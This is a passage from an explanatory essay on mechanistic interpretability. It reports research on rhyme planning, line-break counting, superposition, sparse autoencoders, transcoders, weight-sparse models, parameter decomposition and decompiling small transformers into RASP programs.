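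In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, by contrast, copying the line break had almost no effect at any layer. These models seem to attend back to the word they have to rhyme with whenever the rhyme is needed. A probe could still read the coming rhyme at the line break, even though the models made little or no use of that information there. This is a reason for caution about the grammar experiments, where most of the evidence comes from probes.

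Smaller models show even less planning. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. When Jacopin added features for a new rhyme word at the line break, the word became the *first* word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same. Replacing all the line break's activations with those from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without intervention. He doesn't think this refutes Anthropic's result, because his models are far smaller and he had to find the features differently.

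Part of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a strict test. The model must represent the coming word, and that representation must cause both the word and the earlier words that lead up to it. Some models pass in simple cases, such as writing *an* instead of *a* because *accountant* comes next, but couplets are harder. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) could change the rhyme in Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion weights by adding features. This also changed words in the middle of the line, but the new words didn't necessarily lead up to the new rhyme any better. On the strict test, the *like* before *rabbit* is stronger evidence of planning than the rhyme, because a model can rhyme without a plan if it attends to the earlier rhyme word when it reaches the end of the line.

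Rhyming couplets also require planning in a way that most text doesn't. As a control, Ma and Rui trained probes to predict upcoming tokens in ordinary text. Accuracy fell with distance, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a guess based on word frequency. This rules out a record of the exact words that far ahead that simple probes could read. The test would miss a vaguer plan, such as having the characters call for help, because such a plan could be worded in many ways.

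### When to start a new line

Emails, old text files and comments in code often have lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a model has to put the line breaks in the right places, even though it reads tokens and never sees the page. Later in 2025, another team at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The rule itself is simple. If the current line has $c$ characters, the next word has $w$ and the maximum width is $W$, a new line starts when

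$$c + 1 + w > W$$

If a 40-character line already has 34 characters, *locksmith* doesn't fit (34 + 1 + 9 = 44), but *key* does (34 + 1 + 3 = 38). The model has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break, infer the line width from earlier lines, and predict the next word before determining whether it fits.

The researchers found that the model represents the character count as a position on a curve that winds through about six dimensions of the residual stream. This makes sense because an attention head compares things by multiplying them. The product of two positions on a circle is largest when they line up, whereas the product of two plain numbers keeps growing as the numbers grow.

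Suppose each character adds 6°, so a width of 40 characters is at 240°. A head that turns the count forward by 30° will respond most strongly at 35 characters (210° + 30° = 240°), five before the limit. At 20 characters, the turned count is at right angles to the width, so their product is zero. The model's curve is more complicated than a circle, but some of its heads use this method. They turn the count by different amounts, and together they indicate how much room is left. Later layers compare this with the length of the likely next word.

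Altering the count inside the model changed its predictions of line breaks. The researchers could also cause errors by inserting the characters *@@* into ordinary text. These characters mark the start of a new section in records of code changes, and they diverted the attention of the heads that count from the last line break. The mechanism has an exact description, although a programmer would never have written it this way, since comparing two numbers takes one line of code. Someone who didn't know one head's offset could estimate it from the others.

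### Plot, tone and argument

The agreement circuit works over a few words, the rhyme in Ma and Rui's couplets comes about eight tokens after the line break, and line breaking uses a running count that restarts on every line. In the paragraph about Nora and Tim, *locksmith* already depends on a word from two sentences earlier, and a model writing good prose has to keep track of such dependencies for pages. As the TinyStories samples showed, small models lose track of them long before their grammar fails.

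A larger model might stay on course in at least two ways. It could form a plan and carry it forward, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with *rabbit*. Or it could have no plan and work out the situation again at every token by looking back at the text, as Qwen3-32B seems to do with rhymes. The second option is plausible because everything the model has written so far remains available to its attention heads. But the model would also have to infer from *his other coat, at home* that Nora and Tim can't get into the flat, and no one has described that step well enough for a programmer to write it.

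Tone may be the easiest of the three. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of *small* in English, French and Chinese, and found features that track the language of the prompt. Swapping these features for those of another language made the model answer in that language. A model could keep a narrator British, using words like *flat* and *rang*, in a similar way. The early sentences would switch on a few features, which would then adjust the scores of many words. But the experiment covers only one-word answers, and irony or a slowly rising sense of dread is harder to explain as features switching on or off.

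An argument is harder still, since each step has to follow from earlier ones and lead to a conclusion that the text hasn't reached yet. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues published a paper on representations that a model can put into words and that act like a workspace shared by its parts. A workspace would be a natural place to keep a premise, or the fact that Nora and Tim are locked out. A program would still need rules for what to write there, when to erase it, and how it should affect the next word.

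## Can a trained model be taken apart into pieces that reproduce what it does?

Researchers found most of the mechanisms described so far by picking one behaviour, such as agreement or rhyme, and searching for the parts of the model that produce it. Explaining a whole model this way would require knowing all of its behaviours in advance. Several research groups have therefore split models into pieces first and then studied what each piece does. The most obvious pieces are the neurons, the units of the MLP layers, but a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things.

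### Superposition

The most common explanation for this is superposition, which means that a model represents more features than it has numbers to store them in. Say a model has two numbers in which to record three features: whether a text is in French, whether it is computer code, and whether it is about baseball. It can give each feature a direction, 120° apart from the others:

| Feature | First number | Second number |
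|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Code | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Baseball | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the stored numbers with that feature's direction. For a French novel, the stored numbers are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for French and −0.5 for code and baseball. Replacing negative readings with zero leaves only French. For code with French comments, the two directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), which gives 0.5 for French, 0.5 for code and −1 for baseball. The correct two features are still positive, but their readings are half as strong. If all three features are present, their directions cancel out to (0, 0), and every reading is zero.

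The trick therefore depends on features rarely occurring together. It also leaves neither number with a meaning of its own, since both code and baseball lower the first one. A real model has hundreds or thousands of numbers at each position, enough for a vast number of directions almost at right angles to each other. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe superposition as the idea that an ordinary model approximates a much larger, untangled network with few connections.

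A neuron-by-neuron description of a model would be perfectly accurate, as Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. But it would be unnecessarily long, and many of its parts would have several meanings.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the features from the tangled numbers. It takes the model's activations $x$ at one point, converts them into a much longer list $f$, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

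$$f = \max(0,\, W_e x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + c$$

Training adjusts the weights to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero, for example by minimising

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily active entries count against the result. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would turn (−0.5, 0.87) into (0, 1, 0), meaning "code". Researchers then look at the texts that activate each entry and give it a label. The circuit that Marks and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement is made of features like these.

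The rebuilt activations $\hat{x}$ never match $x$ exactly, so a model that runs on them predicts text less well. The number of features also depends partly on a setting that researchers choose. When they allow a longer list of features, the autoencoder tends to replace one broad feature with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In the extreme case, it could use a separate feature for every text it was trained on, which would explain nothing.

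A sparse autoencoder also describes the model's state at only one point in its computation. Finding "open bracket" in one layer and "closing bracket comes next" in a later one doesn't explain how the model got from one to the other.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so each of its features stands for a step in the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one.

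Researchers replace all the MLP layers with transcoders, run the result on a prompt and draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, and its edges show how much one feature contributes to another. If a feature has an activation of 2 and its weight into another feature is 0.3, the edge between them is 0.6. Researchers then remove the weak edges and try to interpret the rest. Anthropic used such graphs to develop its accounts of how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin and how it prepares the rhyme with *rabbit*.

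Anthropic estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. The graphs also took their attention weights from the original model, so they show what an attention head carried from *Dallas* but not why it attended to *Dallas*.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They argue that a transcoder is a different kind of network from the layer it replaces, and a much wider one, so it can compute things the original layer couldn't and may produce the same output in a different way. This is Wentworth's problem of the boxes with three and five gears, except that here the researchers built the second box, the transcoder, themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues have an interest in the comparison because their paper presents a rival method, but the objection seems right.

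### Models with few connections

Another way to avoid tangled neurons is to train a model that doesn't have them. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each table. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can only read from and write to a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

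They tested the models on 20 tasks that each require a choice between two next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it with a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right token. They fixed everything outside that part at its average activity. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task.

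The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections, and the researchers could explain it completely. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, to find the mark, and the second's as its value, to copy the type. At the end of the string, the copied value raises the score of the matching mark.

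Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should fail to detect the nesting in a long list. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on longer lists, and the complete model did fail. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Wentworth expects a gears-level explanation to yield predictions like this one, which no data on short lists would have suggested.

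The sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult. The researchers examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They also have preliminary results on training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with layers that translate between the two, so that the sparse model could serve as an explanation of the ordinary one.

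*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of Pythia-70M, the ordinary model used for comparison. A sparse model that could hold a conversation would be a good answer to Bushnaq's original question, even if it worked differently from GPT-4. But the circuits explained so far only make narrow choices in Python code.

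### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq's own approach, parameter decomposition, leaves the trained model as it is and splits its weights. It treats all the weights as one long list of numbers and tries to write that list as a sum of pieces, each of which does one job. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a model that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may be scattered over many neurons and several layers, but some combination of them stores the fact. Removing that combination should not change the model's output on text that has nothing to do with the sky.

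The method has gone through three versions. In Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), from early 2025, every piece was as large as the entire model, so 10,000 pieces of a model with 67 million weights would have taken up 670 billion numbers. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, uses much smaller pieces. Both papers tested their methods only on toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. The 2026 version, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), was the first to split a complete language model. It optimises for four properties:

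- Parameter-faithful: the pieces add up to the model's weights.
- Minimal: as few pieces as possible are necessary for any one input.
- Mechanistically faithful: the necessary pieces are enough to produce the output, whatever combination of the other pieces is switched on or off.
- Simple: each piece involves as little computation as possible.

The pieces are rank-one matrices. A weight matrix $W$ is a table of weights that turns one list of numbers into another, and a rank-one matrix is the simplest kind. It consists of a direction $v$ that it reads and a direction $u$ that it writes. For an input $x$, its output is $(v \cdot x)\,u$. The decomposition of one matrix is

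$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first piece adds the two numbers in the input, and the second subtracts one from the other and doubles the result. For the input (1, 1), the second piece computes 1 − 1 = 0, so removing it makes no difference. For (1, −1), the first piece contributes nothing. For (1, 0), both are necessary. Any matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways, so the other properties have to determine which split to use. The method also allows more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which is necessary if the model uses superposition.

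### Switching off what isn't needed

To find out which pieces are necessary, the method trains a second network alongside them. For every piece and every token, this network outputs a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1. A piece with $g = 1$ has to stay on. A piece with $g = 0$ should be removable, wholly or partly. The method then scales each piece by a factor $m$ and runs the model with the altered weights:

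$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$$

The model's output should stay about the same for any values of the numbers $r_c$ from 0 to 1. Training also pushes the importances down, to minimize the number of pieces that the network labels necessary.

A much easier test would require only that the output stay the same when all the unimportant pieces are off, but it would miss pieces that cancel each other. If one piece adds 5 to the score of *his* and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so the easy test would ignore them even though the model is using both. Worse, a decomposition could pass the easy test perfectly and be only a lookup table, with a separate piece for every training text, made up to give the right output on that text and irrelevant everywhere else. The strict test rules this out because the pieces made up for other texts could be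 switched on at any time and would spoil the output.

There are too many combinations to try them all, so SPD chooses the numbers $r_c$ at random. Random choices were too lenient a test for language models. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained pieces this way, they could still find combinations that made the predictions worse than random guessing. VPD therefore adds an adversary, an optimizer that searches for the values of $r_c$ that harm the predictions most, while training adjusts the pieces to withstand those values.

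Even a rank-one piece can do two unrelated things, for instance one when $v \cdot x$ is positive and another when it is negative. VPD discourages this with a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a piece is necessary. Two pieces that are each necessary on a quarter of all tokens therefore receive a smaller total penalty than one piece that is necessary on half of them.

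### How much of the model the pieces recover

Bushnaq and colleagues took apart a four-layer model with 67 million weights, trained on varied English text and code. They split the 24 weight matrices in its attention and MLP layers, about 28 million weights in total, but not the embedding table. The method could use up to 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000, of which an average of 205 are needed for each token. Making more pieces available didn't increase the number used, whereas the transcoders they trained for comparison kept splitting their features.

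| Pieces switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces scaled down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With all the pieces on, the result is just the original weights written differently, so a loss of 2.72 is unsurprising. The fourth row is the most informative because it keeps only the 205 or so pieces that the method identifies as necessary. The rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 means the reduced model gives the actual next token about 20% less probability on average.

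Pretraining compute recovered is the share of the original model's training after which it had the same loss as the reduced model. The reduced model's loss of 2.94 matches the original's when it was about 12% of the way through training. This measure is close to the one Bushnaq asked for in 2024, and using the model's own training record avoids estimating how loss depends on computing power. It is somewhat generous to the reduced model. Optimizers usually take smaller steps towards the end of training, which lowers the loss, so a shorter run planned from the start would probably have reached 2.94 with less than 12% of the computing power.

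OpenAI researchers had earlier reported a figure of 10% for GPT-4, after replacing the activations of a single layer with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. Both methods lose a great deal, but the figures don't reliably show which is better, even though the 12% was recovered with every layer reduced. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the comparison assumes both models made similarly efficient use of their training, which may not be true. The measure is also very sensitive when a model's loss has almost stopped falling. For the small model, a rise in loss of about 0.01 was enough to lose 18% of the compute.

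The comparison with transcoders on the same small model is more direct. When each method was trained in its standard way, the VPD pieces gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both methods with matching objectives, though VPD held up better when the test differed from the training.

### What a determined adversary can do

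The strict test also shows how incomplete the decomposition is. Bushnaq and colleagues gave the adversary more and more steps to find a damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces. They measured the damage as KL divergence, which is the extra surprise from predicting with the altered model when the original model's probabilities are correct.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original |
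|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8 (ln 50,277). After 160 steps, the altered model therefore does far worse than guessing evenly, although every piece the method labelled as fully necessary is still on.

Some of this failure may be harmless. If a model uses superposition, its unused mechanisms still add a little noise. Suppose 1,000 unused pieces each change a score by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Normally the changes nearly cancel. An adversary that keeps the 500 positive ones and removes the others shifts the score by 5, enough to change the prediction completely, but this doesn't show that all 1,000 pieces were necessary. The test makes such shifts harder to produce by using the same combination of pieces for a whole batch of texts, so the adversary has to find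 flaws that affect many texts at once.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know how much robustness to demand, but they suspect that much more is achievable. Until someone settles this, the figure of 205 pieces per token is hard to interpret, because robustness to a stricter adversary might require many more.

### A detector for *it is* and *there is*

The pieces are easier to judge from an example. In the second layer's attention, 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces are in use. Leaving aside the effect of distance, a head's attention score between a later position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is a sum over pairs of these pieces:

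$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\,(u_c \cdot u_{c'})\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

The first factor is how strongly query piece $c$ responds to the later token. The second is how well $c$ matches key piece $c'$ within that head, and the third is how strongly $c'$ responds to the earlier token. A pair has a large effect only if all three factors are large.

One query piece responds to verbs such as *is*, *was* and *seems*, which link a subject to a description. It matches two key pieces, one that responds to *it* and another that responds mainly to *there*, but also to *here* and *it*.

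| Text | Query piece at the verb | Matching key piece | Is the query piece necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *it is* | responds | the piece for *it* | yes |
| *there is* | responds | the piece for *there* | yes |
| *she is* | responds | none | usually not |

After *it is* or *there is*, the head therefore attends back to *it* or *there* and carries information about that word to the verb. This is useful because *there is* often introduces a noun, as in *there is a problem*, while *it is* often leads to an adjective, as in *it is unusual*.

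The detector is crude. It can't distinguish the *it* in *it is mine* from the *it* in *it is unusual*, which refers to nothing. It can also connect a verb to an unrelated *it* in an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues think a better model would probably have a better detector, and they haven't traced what later layers do with the information. Still, this is a gears-level account of a small part of the model, because someone who knew the verbs and the matching could make a reasonable guess at what the key pieces respond to.

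A single piece can also span several attention heads. One head in the model attends mainly to the previous token, like those that work with induction heads, but most other heads in the same layer also do this to some extent. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour to one query piece and one key piece, which are necessary on almost every token. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. Describing the model head by head would therefore mean describing the same mechanism several times.

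### What a list of 10,000 labelled pieces explains

A language model wrote the labels, based on statistics and up to 30 passages in which each piece was important. In a test where another language model had to pick out a passage that didn't belong, the VPD pieces did about as well as transcoder features. But the labels sometimes miss what a piece does. For example, some pieces depend on a token's position near the start of the text, and their labels don't mention it. Another piece is active on female names but also in scientific writing.

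People can use the list to find where to intervene. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons such as :) and replaced the direction it writes with the direction for the letter *o*. The model then tended to finish its emoticons as surprised faces. They chose an easy case, because several of the model's pieces deal only with emoticons. Even so, ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

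It is hard to tell which pieces of a model matter for a prediction, because a few can reproduce it even when others can change it. After the three words *The princess lost*, the model gives *her* a probability of 59%. Six pieces are enough to reproduce this prediction, and they raise the probability to 90%. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female, and two respond to *lost* and make a pronoun more likely. But when an adversary chooses which of the other pieces to switch on, the probability of *her* drops below 0.05%. The smallest set that the researchers found while training against an adversary has 150 pieces, and even with these the adversary can lower the probability to 44%. The researchers didn't try to explain all 150.

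The list of pieces is also roughly as large as the weights it replaces. A piece of an attention matrix consists of 1,536 numbers and a piece of an MLP matrix of 3,840, so 10,000 pieces take up between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million weights. The labels alone would fit into a short book, but a computer can't run them. The pieces are smaller than the weights only for one token at a time, when 205 pieces amount to 1% to 3% of the weights. Finding those 205 requires running the original model and feeding its activations into the second network, and nobody has explained how that network works.

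The 2026 paper draws attribution graphs between pieces, but states that nobody could compute the model's output from such a graph without the model itself. Its conclusion still says that language models solve tasks with algorithms people don't yet know how to design, which was Bushnaq's complaint in 2024.

Most of what is missing concerns how the pieces work together. The MLP unit that adds "basketball" for *Michael* and *Jordan* together, but not for either name alone, is an example. If a separate piece supplies the signal for each name, the labels "Michael" and "Jordan" would both be correct, but they would leave out the fact about basketball, which appears only when the unit receives both signals. Bushnaq and colleagues made a first attempt to measure such interactions. They found some signs that the interactions are simpler than they could have been, but don't consider this evidence definitive.

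## Can a trained model be turned into a readable program?

A program shows how its pieces work together, which a list of labelled pieces leaves out. Bushnaq asked for a sketch in Python, but Python can do things a transformer can't, such as repeating a step until some condition holds. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small programming language without such operations.

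### A language for transformers

Every variable in a RASP program is a list with one entry per token position. A program starts from two such lists, `tokens` and `indices` (the position numbers), and computes new ones with three operations:

- An element-wise operation computes something at each position separately, like an MLP layer.
- `select` compares all pairs of positions and marks those that meet a condition, like the queries and keys of an attention head.
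- `aggregate` averages the values at the positions that each position selected, like the rest of the head.

The handmade transformer that continues *aabaabaab* needed about 340 weights. In RASP, the same rule takes three lines:

```
last_two = select(indices, indices, ==) or select(indices, indices - 1, ==)
balance = aggregate(last_two, 1 if tokens == "a" else -1)
next = "b" if balance == 1 else "a"
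```

For each position, every `select` takes a value from its second list and finds matches for it in the first, so each position is matched with itself and the one before it. `aggregate` then takes the same average as the handmade model's attention head.

A RASP program also gives an upper limit on the number of layers and heads that a task requires. One of Weiss and colleagues' programs counts, for each token, how many different tokens are equally frequent in the text, and it needs at most two layers. They trained a two-layer transformer to do this task and also trained its attention to match the program's. The model reached 99.9% accuracy, and its attention closely resembled the program's. This shows that a transformer can run the program, but not that ordinary training would find it. On other tasks, according to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the attention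 of trained models matched the handwritten programs to varying degrees, and only partly for reversing a string.

Different programs can perform the same task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes six programs that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva made 100 transformers from each program, all at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't show which program a model is running.

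*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream. A program that computes what share of the tokens so far are *x*, for example, becomes a model with a stream of 14 numbers: twelve for the input, one that marks each *x*, and one for the share. Since researchers know exactly what such a model does, they can use it to test interpretability methods. Compiled models are much tidier than trained ones, but superposition appeared when Lindner and colleagues used an optimizer to compress them into a narrower stream. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) describes a neural network that recovers the program from compiled weights, which is easier than recovering one from a normally trained model.

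### Training a model to be a program

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) changed the transformer so that training could only produce readable programs. Each attention head reads one named variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, attends to a single position, and writes its result to a new variable. After training, software converts the model into Python code that computes exactly the same function and runs in an ordinary debugger.

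One of these models learned to recall which number followed a letter earlier in the text. Its first head fetches the token at the previous position. A person would write this as one rule, but the learned program lists the positions case by case: position 3 maps to 2, position 4 maps to 3, and so on. Position 9 maps to 0 instead of 8. The code is readable, but it would fail on a longer text because it has no entry for an eleventh position.

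Friedman and colleagues also trained such programs to find names in text and to classify texts, and the programs performed about as well as standard transformers of similar size. Both tasks involve natural language, but they only require choosing labels from a short list, not writing sentences. Friedman and colleagues concede that learned programs can be complicated and unintuitive. The method also requires a special kind of transformer, so it can't explain a model already trained in the usual way.

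### From 16 million lines to three

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start from ordinary trained transformers. Their models are small relatives of GPT-2, each trained on a single task. For a model that finds the most frequent letter in a string, their method extracts this program, shown here without a setting that makes it ignore the markers at the start and end of the string:

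```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty brackets mean that the program attends to all tokens equally, so `a1` holds each letter's share of the text. `project` turns these shares into output scores, here by multiplying each one by 10,000. *Banana* and its two markers make eight tokens, so *a* has a share of 3/8, *n* 2/8 and *b* 1/8. Their scores are 3,750, 2,500 and 1,250, and the softmax gives *a* almost all of the probability.

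The method begins by translating the whole model into a version of RASP that has softmax attention. It does this by multiplying out sums, as Elhage and colleagues did to get their tables of skip-trigrams. In GPT-2, the stream at position $i$ starts as the sum of a list $t_i$ for the token and a list $p_i$ for the position. If we ignore the query and key weights, an attention score is

$$(t_i + p_i)\cdot(t_j + p_j) = t_i\cdot t_j + t_i\cdot p_j + p_i\cdot t_j + p_i\cdot p_j$$

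Each of the four products becomes a `select` line. A model with one layer and one head also needs two `aggregate` lines, one line for the MLP layer, five `project` lines and a softmax, for a total of 13 lines.

The program grows very quickly with more layers, because every route through the network gets its own variable. With four heads, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. Each head adds a new version of every variable, which makes five times as many, and the MLP then doubles that. The fourth layer therefore receives 2,000 variables, and each of its four heads compares all 4 million pairs of them. These comparisons account for about 16 million of the program's 16,201,616 lines.

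The method then removes the lines that make little difference. It puts a switch on every connection, and switching one off replaces the information it carries with a constant. An optimizer searches for settings that keep the model's predictions nearly the same with as few connections as possible. It switches off large groups of lines first, so the 16 million never have to be written out. Next, the method tries to replace the remaining tables and MLP operations with simple ones from a library, such as "the previous position". Huang and colleagues accept a program if, on at least 90% of inputs, its top prediction matches the model's at every position that counts. They keep the shortest program that passes.

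A four-layer model with 16,201,616 lines and a one-layer model with 56 both shrank to the three-line program above. Huang and colleagues also trained the one-layer model ten times, starting from different random weights. The surviving connections differed between many of these models, but all ten gave the same program.

The extracted programs are more closely tied to the model than a transcoder is, because most of their lines come from the model's own arithmetic. They also apply to inputs of any length the model can read. In contrast, the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for choosing between two names consists of heads acting at particular places in one kind of sentence.

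### How a model copies a list

Another model receives a list of numbers with no repeats, such as *14 23 6 9*, followed by a separator, and has to write the list again. In simplified form, its program is

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1 + end_bias)
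```

At each position, `q` is the value to match and `k` is the value it is compared with. The first four lines are the induction mechanism, which researchers had earlier worked out by hand. `a1` holds the previous token at every position, and `a2` holds the token that followed the current one in the original list. If the model has just written 14, `a2` is 23. After 23 it is 6, and after 6 it is 9. A special rule at the separator starts the copy with the first number. Only the separator followed 9 in the original list, so no number gets a high score after 9, and a constant bias toward the end marker stops the copy.

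The program passes Valentine's third test. If someone erased `k==q-1`, a reader could work out from the later lines that `a1` must hold the previous token.

The program would fail if 14 appeared twice, because two positions would match and `a2` would mix their tokens. If the lists can repeat single numbers but not pairs, the model has to match two tokens at once. Huang and colleagues extracted two different programs from two versions of a model with the same architecture. One uses an MLP layer to represent every combination of three tokens, and the other uses only selection and averaging.

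### Sorting numbers and balancing brackets

For some tasks, the trained model's method differs from the one a programmer chose. For each number, a sorting program written for Tracr counts how many numbers in the list are no larger, which gives that number's place in the sorted list. The trained model sorts *10 15 4 9* by repeatedly finding the next number to write. After 4, it attends most strongly to numbers slightly larger than 4, and an MLP layer selects 9, which receives the most attention. After 15, there is no larger number, so the model's attention spreads out, which causes the MLP layer to end the list.

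The model for nested brackets, which may be at most four deep, uses an even less obvious method. It has to track how many brackets are still open, but attention only gives it averages, so it compares the shares of opening and closing brackets with the share of the start marker, which occurs exactly once. After four opening brackets and one closing one, the shares are 4/6 and 1/6, and the marker's is 1/6. The difference between opening and closing brackets is 3/6, which is below the limit of four times the marker's share, or 4/6, so the model allows another opening bracket. After that bracket, the difference and the limit are both 4/7, so the next one has to be a closing bracket.

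The bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues explained in a model trained on Python code also takes averages, but it fails on long lists because the average becomes too small. The start marker prevents this failure because its share shrinks at the same rate. The MLP operation matched nothing in the library, so people had to feed it examples to discover the rule.

### Which models could be decompiled?

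*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposed that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. This is plausible because a rule such as `k==q-1` works at any length, unlike a list of positions. Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens, tested them on up to 150, and checked which ones they could decompile. The tasks were either algorithmic, such as copying and sorting, or formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule, such as strings of balanced brackets.

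| | Tasks on which the best model handled longer inputs | Decompiled | Tasks on which it failed on longer inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Some models that do badly on longer inputs can still be decompiled. Huang and colleagues found at least three when they retrained models from different random starting weights. Their test also favours models that handle longer inputs, because a program has to match the model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, and the other models behave erratically on the longer ones. Six models were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but failed beyond that. When the program only had to match them up to 50 tokens, three of the six could be decompiled. Huang and colleagues suspect that many models that fail on longer inputs rely on heuristics for which no short program exists.

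A failed decompilation is also only weak evidence that a model has no simple program. The method worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 or 12 deep but failed for a depth of 3, although that model handled longer inputs perfectly. The method replaces layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each layer, with multiplication by fixed numbers. It failed because this replacement changed the model's predictions too much.

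### Could the method work on a language model?

The programs look shorter than they are, because a single line can contain a large table. The first line of the sorting program has one with over 22,000 entries, which follow a simple pattern that nothing in the library matched. Overall, the library could replace only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP operations. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a table like the sorting program's would be as large as Elhage and colleagues' tables for one-layer models. By Huang and colleagues' formula for program length, the exact translation of the smallest GPT-2 would have about 6 × 10³² lines. The method wouldn't need to write them all out, but it would have to find the few that matter.

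The method also requires GPT-2's way of marking positions, which uses a separate list of numbers for each position and which most newer models have abandoned. Layer normalization may be less of a problem, since Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers removed it from GPT-2 models with little loss of performance. For algorithmic tasks, the 90% test considers only the top prediction, which isn't enough for writing varied text.

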